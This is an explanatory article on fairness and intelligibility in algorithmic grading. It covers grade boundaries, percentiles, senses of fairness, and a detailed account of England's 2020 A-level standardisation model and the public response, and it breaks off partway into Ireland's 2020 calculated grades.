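# Fairness in algorithmic grading and test scores: what students and teachers accept as a fair and intelligible comparison

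## How marks are compared, and what makes a comparison fair or intelligible

Algorithmic grading uses a fixed calculation to turn candidates' work, or other information about them, into a grade or test score. The calculation may be a simple table that converts marks to grades, a statistical adjustment that an examination authority applies to teachers' grades, or a learned model, which is software with a scoring rule fitted to examples instead of written by hand. Every such calculation compares a candidate with classmates, the other people who took the examination that year, earlier pupils at the same school, or a written standard. Students, parents and teachers have often disputed these comparisons because they thought them unfair or could not follow them.

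### From a raw mark to a grade

Suppose Amina sits a mathematics paper worth 100 marks, and an examiner using a mark scheme gives her 62. This is her raw mark, the points she earned before any adjustment. To turn it into a grade, somebody has to set the grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade. If a B starts at 60 and an A at 70, Amina gets a B. Some testing bodies instead convert the raw mark to a common scale and report a scaled score, so that people who sat different versions of a test can be compared.

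Countries differ over whether a grade boundary may move. According to *What do I have to do to get the grade*, a review of how examinations set their standards (Meadows, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2025), the boundary in France and Ireland stays at the same mark every year, and changing it would cause an outcry. In England, exam boards shift the boundaries slightly each year to allow for the difficulty of the paper. They do this for GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16, and for A levels, which they take at about 18 and use to apply to university. Amina's 62 could therefore earn a B one summer and an A after a much harder paper.

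One way to set grade boundaries is norm-referenced grading, which compares each candidate with a reference group and grades them by their position in it. Intelligence tests work like this. The publisher first tries the test on a representative sample, then scales the scores so that the sample's average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Later test-takers get a score that locates them in that sample. A stricter version, cohort-referencing, awards fixed shares of each grade to everyone who takes an examination in a given year or sitting. If the top 10% get an A, one candidate can move up only when another moves down, whereas a whole year group can improve when it is compared with a fixed sample from the past.

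Criterion-referenced grading, as in a driving test, measures work against a stated standard, however many people reach it. It suits school subjects less well because the standard has to be put into words. Meadows and colleagues cite the assessment researcher Mike Cresswell's example of a requirement in England's National Curriculum that pupils "use conventional punctuation", which leaves unclear how many mistakes a pupil may make before failing it. Strict criteria can also deny an otherwise strong candidate a grade because of one weakness. *Mythbusting 3 common misconceptions* (2017), a post by England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, gives this as the reason GCSEs have never used them. In GCSEs, good work in one area can make up for poor work in another. If examiners had treated the published grade descriptions as absolute requirements, very few students would have met all of those for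 a grade C.

Newton (2011), in *A level pass rates and the enduring myth of norm-referencing*, used old results to show that A levels did not run on quotas, contrary to a common belief in Britain. At the Cambridge board in 1980, 85% of candidates passed German and 68% passed economics. The Latin pass rate fell from 84% to 72% between 1970 and 1972, which no quota would have allowed. Examiners judged the overall quality of the scripts, then checked their judgement against a rule of thumb that similar cohorts should get similar results. Newton calls this attainment-referencing, and English boards still work this way. They depart from the rule of thumb when there is evidence that the cohort has changed. Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) reports that a separate test had found a long-term trend of slightly better mathematics, and that the regulator told boards to take this into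 account in setting some GCSE boundaries.

### One raw mark, three percentiles

A percentile is the percentage of a reference group who scored at or below a given mark. It is easy to confuse with the percentage of marks earned. Amina earned 62% of the marks regardless of who else sat the paper, but her percentile depends on the group she is compared with. The figures below are invented, and the international cohort includes the national one.

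| Reference group | People | Scored 62 or lower | Amina's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her class | 25 | 10 | 40th |
| National cohort | 200,000 | 140,000 | 70th |
| International cohort | 500,000 | 275,000 | 55th |

Amina learns from the class figure that 15 of her 24 classmates scored higher than she did, which matters if her teacher is choosing pupils for an advanced group. She cannot learn from it that the class is strong. A few marks can also change the figure a lot. If two classmates scored 63 and 64, two more marks would have lifted her to the 48th percentile. In the national cohort, with perhaps 3,000 people on each mark, the same two marks would have moved her only from the 70th to the 73rd.

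The national percentile in mathematics is the useful comparison for a student who is competing for university places with the other students it ranks. It leaves out everyone her age who gave up mathematics earlier, so it doesn't show where she stands among all young people in the country.

The international percentile is the hardest to interpret, because different sorts of people take the test in different places. The test might be compulsory in Amina's country, while only pupils at fee-paying schools take it abroad. Real international cohorts are uneven too. Residents of India account for 23% of all sittings of the GMAT, a business-school admissions test, according to GMAC's *Profile of GMAT Testing*. If that share changed, and if Indian candidates' scores differed from the rest, everyone's percentile would shift without anyone answering a question differently. On the SAT, an American university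 admissions test, the percentiles for all testers are based on three recent cohorts who took it in their last school year anywhere in the world, according to College Board's *Understanding SAT Scores*. College Board also urges caution in using scores to compare schools or states, because participation and test-taker populations differ between them (*2025 Total Group SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report*, 2025).

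Any error in the 62 also affects all three percentiles. This is why College Board prints a score range beside each score, showing how much the result would probably vary if the student took another version of the test under identical conditions. The percentiles also don't show what Amina can do. She might have earned a little over half the marks on every question, or answered most of the paper perfectly and left the geometry blank.

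### A harder paper and a generous teacher

Suppose half the candidates are randomly assigned to Paper A and half to Paper B, and the averages are 60 and 55. The two halves should be about equally able, so the five-mark gap suggests that Paper B was harder. In the simplest case, an authority can add five marks to every Paper B score, so that 57 on Paper B counts the same as Amina's 62 on Paper A. This is equating, which adjusts scores from different versions of a test so that equal scores mean equal performance. The same rule applies to everyone who sat Paper B, and each person's score still depends on their own answers. But if abler candidates happened to sit Paper A, part of the gap reflects their ability, and the adjustment gives Paper B candidates too many marks.

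Generous teachers pose a different problem when there is no common exam paper and schools instead submit teacher estimates, the grades they expected their students to achieve. Suppose a teacher submits 12 As for a class of 20, at a school that has averaged six in recent years. A standardisation model, a statistical procedure that adjusts teachers' grades towards an expected distribution, might reduce the 12 to about six. The model cannot distinguish a generous teacher from an unusually good class, because either could produce 12 As, but an outside examiner could do so by re-marking a sample of the students' work.

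Somebody must also decide which pupils lose their A, and it is usually those the teacher ranked lowest. Their grades are lowered to correct someone else's judgement, based on what other pupils achieved, and they have no chance to answer questions that could show the correction is wrong. The best-known example is the A-level grades that England first issued in 2020.

### Four senses of "fair"

In *Attitudes to fair assessment in the light of COVID-19* (Shaw and Nisbet, 2021), Stuart Shaw, for many years a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, and Isabel Nisbet, the first chief executive of Ofqual, list four main things people mean when they call a grade unfair.

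Formal fairness is the correct application of a rule. If a clerk wrongly adds up Amina's marks as 52 and she gets a C as a result, her grade is formally unfair, and adding the marks up again corrects it. Formal fairness doesn't require the rule itself to be fair. Bouville (2008), in *Exam fairness*, an essay on engineering examinations, points out that a teacher could treat every student identically under a rule that gives credit for a name beginning with B.

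Fairness in the implied contractual sense means meeting the legitimate expectations of the people affected. Suppose a teacher announces that an examination will cover six chapters, but a quarter of the marks come from the seventh. The students planned their revision around what the teacher told them, so they have a complaint against the teacher even if they all lost the same number of marks. Bouville doubts that this should be called "unfair", because untaught material tends to lower everyone's grade and favours nobody in particular. That is right if fairness is only about comparing students with each other.

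Relational fairness means treating like cases alike, so two candidates who write the same answer should get the same mark, whatever their school or race. It is harder to decide which differences are relevant. Bouville imagines a match between Tiger Woods and Roger Federer in which the rules of golf apply equally to both, but the choice of golf settles the result. Time limits raise a similar problem, since a short examination favours quick students and a long one favours careful students. Comparing the two groups cannot show which limit is fair. The examiner needs some outside purpose to decide that, and Bouville proposes asking what would make the students better engineers.

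Differences in what candidates had the chance to learn can also be relevant. *Debra P. v. Turlington*, which American courts considered four times between 1979 and 1984, concerned a literacy test that Florida required for a high school diploma. Black students had done very badly on it compared with white students. Their side argued that those who failed might never have been taught the content, because they had earlier attended segregated schools. One court said that a test of material not taught to the students is unfair.

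Retributive fairness means that a grade is a deserved reward for what the candidate did. Bouville gives an example where this is missing. One student works through textbook problems for days, while another does a single problem, which then appears on the exam. The lazier student's grade came from luck, even though the examiner followed the rules, kept every promise and treated both students alike.

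Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, write that any notion of fairness is inherently based in social comparison. This fits the relational sense well but the retributive sense poorly, since one can ask whether Amina deserved her B without knowing anyone else's grade. Their chapter is about bias between groups, but they acknowledge that a process can be free of bias and still be arbitrary, as it would be if a university admitted students by random number.

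Different senses of fairness can conflict, as an example in *Fair high-stakes assessment in the long shadow of Covid-19* (Nisbet and Shaw, 2022) shows. A teacher has ten students whose work is of grade A standard, each with about an 80% chance of an A in the examination. In a normal year, two of them would have a bad day and get a B. If the authority cancels the examination and instead uses a calculation that gives an A to the eight students the teacher ranked highest and a B to the other two, the number of As is the same as an examination would have produced. But the two students with a B did not have a bad day, and their teacher thought their work was worth an A.

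Their case is stronger than it first looks. If all ten students had the same chance of slipping, and exactly two were going to slip, the bottom two in the ranking would be that pair only one time in 45. A ranking that carries real information improves those odds, but it cannot show that a particular student would have slipped. Nisbet and Shaw also argue that anyone who thinks the two students deserve an A has some reason to question ordinary examinations, where one bad day can mean a B.

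In *What is fair assessment*, Nisbet and Shaw say they believe that a fair system needs both equality and desert, and that assessment specialists have thought too much about groups and too little about individuals. They acknowledge that if desert is given more weight, work that students do in different classrooms may not be strictly comparable.

### Fair, and felt to be fair

Felt fairness is whether the people affected perceive a result or procedure as fair. Shaw and Nisbet distinguish this from whether the result or procedure is actually fair, since perceptions can be mistaken. Students are more likely to overlook unfairness that benefits them. Bouville remarks that a student will not complain about a good grade, however unfair it is.

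After a public outcry in Britain in 2020, governments dropped the calculated grades and gave students their teachers' estimates where these were higher. The regulators in England and Wales later said that the estimates had treated different types of school less evenly than the calculation had, but few people objected to the estimates. Shaw and Nisbet judge that some of the earlier anger was well founded, because the calculation had taken so little account of each student's own work. A strong feeling of unfairness can lead an investigator to a sense of fairness that the designers neglected, but it cannot replace the investigation.

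Whether people see a standard as fair can depend on how it affects them. Nisbet and Shaw suggest that a parent might approve of a uniform national standard in a focus group and then protest when it lowers their child's grade. Culture also seems to matter. *Fairness in Classroom Assessment* (2025), from NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, cites a study by Tata (2005) in which American students perceived more unfairness when they had no say, while Chinese students minded more about a lack of respect and about teachers who did not justify the grade.

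### Three levels of intelligibility

Intelligibility is how far the people affected can follow a score, check it and give reasons for it. An authority can publish its method, and a candidate may be able to reproduce the score or see why the method is reasonable. One of these happens without the others more often than one might expect.

Amina's B does well on the first two counts. The board prints its grade boundaries, so with her marked script she can add up the marks and look up the grade. It is much harder to explain why a B begins at 60. The boundary comes from a mixture of statistics and examiners' judgement that no single document sets out. Meadows and colleagues regard this as a real weakness of attainment-referencing. In 2024 the boundaries for a GCSE English language paper rose sharply, and a petition called for more openness about how boards set them. This is an old argument. Cresswell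 argued in a research paper that consistent standards rest on value judgements for which nobody can lay down precise rules. According to Tes, Newton replied that this left the system hard for the public to understand and potentially unfair to candidates, who did not know the rules examiners used to judge them.

Anyone can see why an English examination should reward punctuation, yet two honest markers may disagree about whether a pupil has met the punctuation criterion. A candidate cannot rerun a standardisation model, even if the authority publishes every formula, because the calculation requires other pupils' marks and rankings. A learned model may produce the same score each time an engineer runs it, but the score may come with no reason that a student could weigh or dispute.

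More openness is not always better. Publishers of norm-referenced tests keep their questions secret because coaching on the actual questions would spoil the comparison with the original sample. Sharing detailed criteria can also demotivate students. Meadows and colleagues cite Harry Torrance's research on vocational courses, where this happened when lecturers handed out the criteria, sent students away to produce matching evidence and ticked off the list.

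### Evidence about what people think

Of the usual sources, only a survey can estimate how common a view is, and only if its sample resembles the population. Ofqual commissions one every year from the polling company YouGov. In *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* (2026), 75% of respondents agreed that GCSEs are well understood, 48% that standards are maintained from year to year, and 46% that the marking is accurate. Among young people, 41% said the same grade is getting harder to achieve, while 48% of employers said it is getting easier.

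Ofqual's *Background information for perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* (2026) reports sample sizes of 298 young people, 250 employers and 1,036 members of the public, along with teachers, head teachers, parents and university staff. The headline percentages weight these seven groups equally, so the 250 employers count for as much as the 1,036 members of the public, and the 48% is an average across groups, not the share of people in England who hold the view. For a group of about 300, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way. Agreeing that GCSEs are "well understood by people" also doesn't show that a respondent could work out a grade from a script.

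Interviews are better for finding out people's reasons. A researcher can ask a student whether the trouble was a broken promise, unequal treatment or a grade the student did not deserve, and can follow up an unclear answer. But interviewers usually speak to few people, and often to those who volunteer. A review for the Scottish Government described students "crying and screaming" at the cancellation of the 2020 examinations. Readers could learn from this how hard the news hit some students, but not how many took it calmly.

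A protest is good evidence that some people have a grievance and care enough to give up a day for it, but it does not measure how common their view is. If 1,000 of 250,000 candidates gather outside a ministry, the other 99.6% may agree with them, disagree or not have thought about it. Students who are happy with their grades have no reason to turn up, and the size of a crowd depends on train fares, organisers and the news as well as on opinion. An absence of protest is just as hard to interpret. Shaw and Nisbet suggest that "outrage fatigue" may partly explain why the uneven teacher estimates of 2020 drew so little comment.

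Petitions at least record a complaint in writing, with a known date and a count of supporters. However, the organiser chooses the words, signing takes almost no effort, and nobody counts the people who read the petition and decided not to sign.

Court records are most useful for showing how a score was produced, because a court can order an authority to hand over documents and can question its officials under oath. They are a poor guide to general opinion, because lawyers choose the claimants and arguments most likely to succeed. A complaint that thousands of students share may never appear in the records if the law offers no remedy for it. A judge who upholds a grading system has found it lawful but may still think it unfair.

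## England, 2020: A-level grades tied to a school's past results

On 18 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government announced that it would close England's schools to most pupils and cancel that summer's exams. Universities and employers still wanted grades. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told Ofqual to make sure students received them and, as far as possible, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years. Ofqual described its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report of more than 300 pages.

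### What the schools sent in

A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. In early June, each school or college sent its exam board a "centre assessment grade" for every student in every subject, which was the teachers' estimate of the grade the student would have got if lessons and exams had gone ahead. Teachers also ranked the students within each grade, which gave the boards a single ranking of each school's students in each subject, from strongest to weakest. Ofqual told schools not to disclose the grades or rankings to students or parents, so that nobody could press teachers to change them.

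Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their students more than their grade estimates. Earlier research had found that about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Predicted and actual grades still correlated fairly strongly, at between 0.76 and 0.85. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for every student still ranks them correctly.

The estimates in 2020 were generous too. Teachers put 37.7% of entries at A or A*, compared with 25.2% of results in 2019. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 teaching staff, and nearly all said they had estimated what each student should have been able to achieve, without allowing for the few who do worse than expected every year.

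### From the school's record to this year's grades

For a class of ordinary size, the exam boards first pooled the school's A-level results in the subject from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and worked out the percentage of students who had reached each grade or better.

The exam boards then adjusted each school's past results for prior attainment, which for A-level students meant their GCSE results. They sorted students across the country into ten bands by average GCSE grade and calculated what share of each band had gone on to get each A-level grade. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.1% of the bottom band. The boards used these national rates to predict grades for each school's past students and for its present students. The difference between the two predictions measured how much stronger or weaker the present group was.

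The core formula, applied to one grade at a time, is:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- c is the percentage of the school's past students who got that grade or better.
- p is the percentage of those past students who would have done so at the national rates.
- q is the percentage of present students who would do so at the national rates.
- r is the share of students with usable GCSE records, in the past group or the present group, whichever share is lower.
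- P is the percentage of present students who should get that grade or better.

The correction is small when few students have GCSE records, because r is small. If no students have them, the school gets the same results as in past years.

Suppose Nadia is the best chemist her school has ever taught. Her teacher estimates an A* for her and ranks her first in a class of 20. None of the 60 students who took chemistry at the school over the previous three years got an A*. The exam boards have GCSE records for 54 of those 60 students (90%) and for 19 of the 20 current students (95%), so r is 0.9. The table uses invented figures for a class somewhat stronger than the earlier classes.

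| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Predicted, past students (p) | Predicted, present students (q) | New distribution (P) | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 2% | 4% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 10% | 12% | 17% | 14.5% | 3 |
| B | 35% | 38% | 46% | 42.2% | 8 |
| C | 75% | 74% | 80% | 80.4% | 16 |
| D | 95% | 93% | 95% | 96.8% | 19 |
| E | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 20 |

At A*, the sum is 0 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 1.8%, or 0.36 of a student in a class of 20, which rounds to zero. The boards then assign the new grades in the order of the teacher's ranking, and Nadia, at the top, gets one of the three As. Her teacher's estimate of an A* has no effect except to put her first in the ranking.

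Excellent GCSE results would not have been enough to get Nadia an A*. At the rates in Ofqual's illustration, a student in the top national band for GCSE results adds 0.36 of an A* to the school's prediction, which must reach 0.5 to round up to one. One such student in an otherwise typical class could not bring a school like hers its first A* at this stage, although two might.

The same arithmetic applied at the bottom of the class. In Ofqual's worked example, a school had 35 students, and four of its 89 past students had failed. The formula put 96.9% of the new class at E or better, which meant 34 students, so the student ranked last got a U.

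### The national adjustment

One more step could change Nadia's grade. The boards had to make sure that the grades from thousands of schools added up to a believable national total. They gave each student a notional mark based on the student's rank and how close the school had come to earning another higher grade. An A began at 500 and an A* at 600. Nadia's mark would be about 594, because her school fell only slightly short of its first A*.

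The boards then moved the lines between grades until the national results matched a prediction based on the whole country's GCSE results. If they had lowered the A* line from 600 to 594, everyone in the country with at least 594 marks would have got an A*, including Nadia, who would have kept her A under the old line.

### The exception for small classes

Ofqual judged that no statistical model could reliably predict the results of a handful of students. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry in the past years, an average that stays low if either number is low. If the mean was below 5, students received their teachers' estimates. Above 15, exam boards used the statistics alone, and in between they blended the two. A class with eight students in 2020 and 24 in the past years had a harmonic mean of 12, so the estimates counted for 30% of its grade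 distribution and the statistics for 70%.

If Nadia had been one of three chemistry students at a school that had taught nine in the previous three years, the figure would have been 4.5 and she would have received her A*.

Because the estimates were generous, subjects with many small classes did very well. About 72% of the schools and colleges offering Latin had small entries, and the share of Latin students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, where 9% had small entries, the difference was 0.4 points. Ofqual had expected something like this. It could have offset the excess by marking down students in larger classes, but it decided that this would harm those students through no fault of their own, and let the overall results rise instead.

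The exception also helps to explain why independent schools seemed to do so well, since they tend to teach smaller classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. But independent schools started from a much higher level, and both they and comprehensives increased their share by roughly a tenth. At grade C and above, comprehensives gained slightly more than independent schools. On these figures, the large colleges have the strongest grounds for complaint, because they gained only 0.3 points at either level.

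### Results day and the withdrawal

Students received their calculated grades on Thursday 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level entries, 58.7% received the grade the teacher had estimated. Another 39.1% received a lower grade, with 35.6% down one grade, 3.3% down two and 0.2% down more than two. About 2% received a higher grade.

Most students take more than one A level, so the share of students affected was larger than the share of entries. Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) found in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that 68% of 18-year-old candidates received at least one grade below the teacher's estimate. About one in ten fell three or more grades below their estimates in total, most often by one grade in each of three subjects. Among popular subjects, the share of entries graded below the estimate ranged from 23% in product design to 51% in biology. Of the entries that teachers estimated at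 E, 28% received a U.

Students protested, including outside the Department for Education in London. On Monday 17 August Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue every A-level grade as the teacher's estimate or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. GCSE students, whose results were due three days later, received grades under the same rule. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from 27.6% under the calculation to 38.1%.

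Some later accounts misstate who lost out. Kikerpill, Siibak and Männiste write in *When Postal Codes Matter More Than Studying* that the algorithm lowered nearly 36% of the grades of students from more marginalised groups, and they call this bias. But Ofqual's figure of 35.6% is the share of all entries in England that fell by exactly one grade, whatever the student's background.

Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides students into three groups by the deprivation of their neighbourhoods. Compared with the teachers' estimates, the share of grades at C or above fell by 10.4 points in the most deprived group and 8.3 in the least deprived. The share at A or above fell by 10.4 points in the most deprived group and 11.4 in the least deprived. Students in the most deprived group still received slightly more grades at C or above than the same group in 2019. Noden and his co-authors found no evidence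 that poorer students were more likely to lose three grades, once they had taken schools and subjects into account.

### What school staff expected

School staff had become sceptical well before results day. In surveys by the education magazine Tes, reported in *Just 26% teachers see A-level and GCSE grading as fair* (2020), the share of staff in England who said the process would be fair for all students fell from 39% in May to 24% in July. Of the 5,928 staff surveyed in July, 35% said it would not be fair and 32% were unsure. The 26% in the headline is the share among the 4,507 teachers in the July survey.

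Magazine readers who choose to answer an online survey may not be typical of teachers. The question was also demanding because it asked whether students would "all" get a fair deal. A teacher who expected the system to misjudge one student in a hundred could honestly have answered no.

In their comments, several respondents objected to the use of past results. One of them had taken over a year group after a terrible set of results and thought that the students and staff had since done much better. Others worried about students who improve sharply in the spring, after their last mock exam. One respondent thought the grades would be no more unfair overall than exams, although the unfairness might affect different students.

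In an Ofqual survey with more than 850 full responses, class teachers also rated their confidence in their own grades in the 80s out of 100 on average. This probably helps explain why they resented a calculation that set most of those grades aside.

Support for the principle had been higher in Ofqual's earlier public consultation, where 54% of respondents agreed with giving statistical expectations more weight than teachers' estimates and about a third disagreed. Respondents to both the consultation and the Tes surveys chose to take part, so the results cannot be compared directly. Those who answered the consultation were also judging a general rule before anyone knew which students would lose out.

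### What students and others told the press

Montacute and Holt-White reported in 2020 that, before the results came out, some students thought it unfair to be graded by a calculation they could not inspect or influence. Holt-White and Cullinane found that students surveyed in April 2021, who expected their teachers alone to decide their grades, were more confident that their results would be fair than students surveyed a year earlier.

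Kikerpill and colleagues studied how students, parents, teachers and politicians argued about the grades in the news. They collected 329 English-language articles from 122 outlets, published between July 2020 and October 2021. They searched the articles for the four senses of fairness that Nisbet and Shaw describe and found all four.

People seldom used the formal sense on its own. Almost everyone who cared whether the boards had applied the formula correctly also cared how Ofqual chose it and what it did to students. The researchers conclude that in public argument the application of a rule is hard to separate from its origins and effects. The English case fits that conclusion, because an accurate calculation would still have given Nadia an A.

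Some students described broken expectations in their accounts of results day, which is unfairness in the implied contractual sense. One had put her faith in her teachers and the system, and said she burst into tears in front of her headteacher. A letter writer argued that a school's past results had no bearing on how an individual student had performed that year.

Some students complained that tying grades to a school's past results created a "postcode lottery". One of them attended a west London comprehensive with excellent teachers and a strong record. He expected the system to suit him but objected on behalf of students elsewhere, so self-interest cannot explain every objection.

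To illustrate the retributive sense of fairness, the researchers quote a student who wanted the chance to prove their ability to examiners and earn the grade they deserved, instead of receiving one from an algorithm "or even allocated by a teacher". This suggests that not all students preferred their teachers' judgement. The quotation dates from October 2020, when the government was planning the 2021 examinations, as does some of the study's other evidence. A pupil quoted under formal fairness was complaining about advance notice of examination topics in 2021, which was unrelated to the calculated grades.

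The researchers also noticed that people talked about the algorithm as if it had acted by itself, which could draw blame away from the ministers and officials responsible. Some newspapers called it "rogue", although it had worked as its designers intended.

The study gives no counts, so readers cannot tell from it which sense of fairness mattered most to people. Nearly a quarter of the articles it used came from *The Guardian*, and journalists had already chosen whom to quote. The study's mistake about the 36% undermines its claim of bias against marginalised students, but not its account of how people argued.

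### Were students judged by other people's results?

Nadia's grade depended on how 60 students she didn't know had done in earlier years, how well her classmates had done in their GCSEs, and where her teacher had ranked her. Her own performance in chemistry counted only through that rank, which could go no higher once she was first.

Ordinary grade boundaries also depend partly on other people's results, but they are the same for every candidate who sits the paper, and anyone who writes a good enough script will reach them. In 2020, two equally good students could face different limits on their grades because they went to different schools. A school's past results help predict how many of its students will get an A* in chemistry, but they are not a reason to grade two equally good chemistry students differently.

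Ofqual's better defence was that its model was accurate. It tested several models on the 2019 results and chose the one that came closest to students' actual grades. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, with the smallest entries left out, the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result. Ofqual described this as broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking.

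The test was easier than the real task, however, because it assumed that schools' rank orders were correct. In 2020 teachers had to rank students without an examination, often across several classes. Tom Benton, an assessment researcher, later estimated the reliability of teachers' forecast grades at about 0.72, where 1 would be perfect, compared with about 0.93 for A-level examinations. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard, because a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

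A model with no bias on average can still make predictable mistakes about particular people. This one was bound to underrate exceptional students at schools with weak records, and students at schools that were about to improve. Ofqual considered allowing for improvement but found that few schools improved steadily. Only 0.8% had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. Ofqual could reasonably conclude that nobody could identify the improving schools in advance, but the model still underrated their students.

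Students also could not prove their case afterwards because, as Noden and colleagues acknowledge, no one can know whether an individual's teacher estimate or calculated grade was closer to what an exam would have produced. Students could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for many who hoped to start university that year. The exam boards issued 15,881 A-level grades in the autumn series, about 2% of the summer's number.

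So the objection holds, and it is strongest for students at the top and bottom of a class. But the unadjusted estimates also put students with strict teachers at a disadvantage to those with lenient ones. Ofqual compared its adjustment to exam boards' moderation of coursework, but coursework moderators read samples of students' work, and in 2020 the boards had no common piece of work to read. Other authorities disagreed about using schools' past results. The International Baccalaureate included a school factor in its grades that summer, while Ireland removed schools' past results from its calculation after England withdrew its adjusted grades.

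### Keeping the value of a grade

Ministers and Ofqual also wanted the adjustment because students of 2020 would compete for places and jobs with people who had taken exams in 2019 or would take them later. If the boards had accepted the estimates, the share of A-level grades at A or above would have risen by 12.5 percentage points in one year. Geoff Barton, who led a union of school and college leaders, told Tes that such a rise would be unfair on past cohorts, though he expected the calculated grades to feel unfair to students who received less than they had hoped for.

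The 2021 results support the prediction. The government cancelled exams again and used teachers' grades without a statistical adjustment, and 44.3% of A-level grades were A or above. An A from 2021 is much weaker evidence of where a student ranked in their year than an A from 2019.

The value of a grade depends on how many people get it, but a limit on the national total does not settle who should go without. If only 100 of 140 students with an estimate of A can have one, there are many ways to choose the 40 who miss out. Ofqual used each school's record because it wanted to remove differences in how generously schools estimated grades. That is a serious aim, but the need to prevent grade inflation does not explain why Nadia should be among the 40.

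Researchers at University College London and the London School of Economics found that the teachers' grades favoured the children of graduates. But the regulator's report, Ofqual's *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020), found no systemic disadvantage by socioeconomic status or protected characteristics such as sex and ethnicity. Even so, Ofqual found that the calculated grades would have followed the usual patterns between groups of students more closely than the final grades did, according to Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual*.

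Both findings may be right. Ofqual measured background by neighbourhood deprivation and eligibility for free school meals. Neither measure shows whether a student's parents went to university, and a graduate's child can live on the same street as a child whose parents left school at 16.

The teachers' grades of 2020 and 2021 were fairer in that they were closer to what students expected and came from judgements of each student's own work. They were less fair in that similar students were less likely to get the same grade in different years, and probably at different schools. Students in 2021 had also missed more teaching, and some had missed far more than others.

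Formal fairness was much the same under all these arrangements, since most schools seem to have followed the guidance, but the 2021 system exposed teachers to more pressure. In a survey of 3,221 teachers, 15% said at least one parent had approached or pressed them about a grade. In a separate Tes survey, 2% of teachers admitted that such pressure had influenced them.

### Why publishing the method did not win people over

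Ofqual published far more about its method than most examination authorities do, but much of it came late. *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (Ofqual, 2020) said it was important for the arrangements to be fully transparent and pointed to a short film and a factsheet, but Ofqual withheld the precise details until results day. Students who wanted to understand a disappointing grade got the formula that same morning, in a very long technical report, when some of them also had to try to save a university place.

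Nadia might have followed the algebra, but to check her own grade she would have needed her rank, her classmates' GCSE results and the final national grade boundaries. Her school had been told not to disclose her rank.

Ofqual's public statements also gave students the wrong idea of what to expect. Five days before the results, a spokesperson told Tes that boards would calculate grades using both the estimates and the rank order, and that the vast majority of students would get the estimated grade or one within a grade of it. The system as a whole did use both, but in larger classes the estimates had no effect on the grades. Tes had reported the day before that statement that this applied to about 60% of A-level results in subjects with large entries. The claim about the vast majority of students proved correct, at 96.4%, but that figure includes every student who dropped by one grade.

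Newspapers reported that an algorithm had "downgraded" nearly 40% of results. This was misleading, since for most of those results the calculation did not start from the teacher's grade. But the teacher's grade was the only one students could compare theirs with, and Ofqual itself had published a table of estimates "adjusted down".

Ofqual had ranked transparency and ease of explanation below its other aims. A simpler formula might have prevented some confusion, but it would not have removed the grievance. A student who worked through the report would have learned that her school's past results had ruled out the top grade for her, however well she knew chemistry. Understanding the method would have given her more reason to object to it.

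Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual at the time, wrote in 2021 that ministers had made a "colossal error of judgement" in thinking the public would accept calculated grades. He also reported that students had understood why some statistical moderation was needed.

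## Ireland, 2020: calculated grades without the school's past results

Ireland had also planned to use each school's past results. Its final school examination, the Leaving Certificate, largely decides who gets which university place. The Central Applications Office (CAO) turns each grade into points, and courses take the applicants with the most. On 8 May 2020 the Irish government decided to issue "calculated grades" in place of that summer's examinations, and it later set 7 September as results day. England withdrew its adjusted grades three weeks before that date, and Irish ministers then removed schools' past results from their own calculation before results day.

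### Marks instead of grades

Irish teachers estimated a percentage mark for each student in each subject and ranked the class. The principal then reviewed the marks, as Chief Justice O'Donnell (2022) explained in a Supreme Court judgment. English schools had submitted only grades and a ranking. Suppose a teacher expected her three best chemistry students to score 94, 78 and 77. In a large class, the English calculation would have used only their order, while the Irish one could also use the 16-mark gap between the first two.

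The Department of Education's *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020), a long set of questions and answers for students, lists the other data that officials originally planned to combine with the estimates:

- the present class's results in the Junior Cycle exams, which Irish pupils take at about 15
- the school's own Leaving Certificate results from 2017, 2018 and 2019
- national Leaving Certificate results from those years, linked to the same students' Junior Cycle results
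- the usual national spread of results in each subject

The national records showed how students with given Junior Cycle results usually did in the Leaving Certificate. Officials used these records to predict the range of marks in each class, and combined the prediction with the school's estimates. A class's combined Junior Cycle results could raise or lower everyone's marks, but a student's own results did not decide their grade. The calculation kept the teacher's ranking, and students with the same estimate in the same subject and level at the same school got the same final mark.

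Teachers' estimates tended to bunch around grade boundaries, although the department had warned against this. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that the department smoothed each school's estimates to deal with the bunching.

### What ministers changed on 1 September

The government approved two changes proposed by Norma Foley, the education minister, on 1 September. Officials would leave out the school's past results and rely less on the usual national spread of results. The department explained that critics had accused other countries' systems of treating students at disadvantaged schools unfairly, in a "post-code lottery", and had criticised systems that altered schools' judgements just to keep results in line with earlier years.

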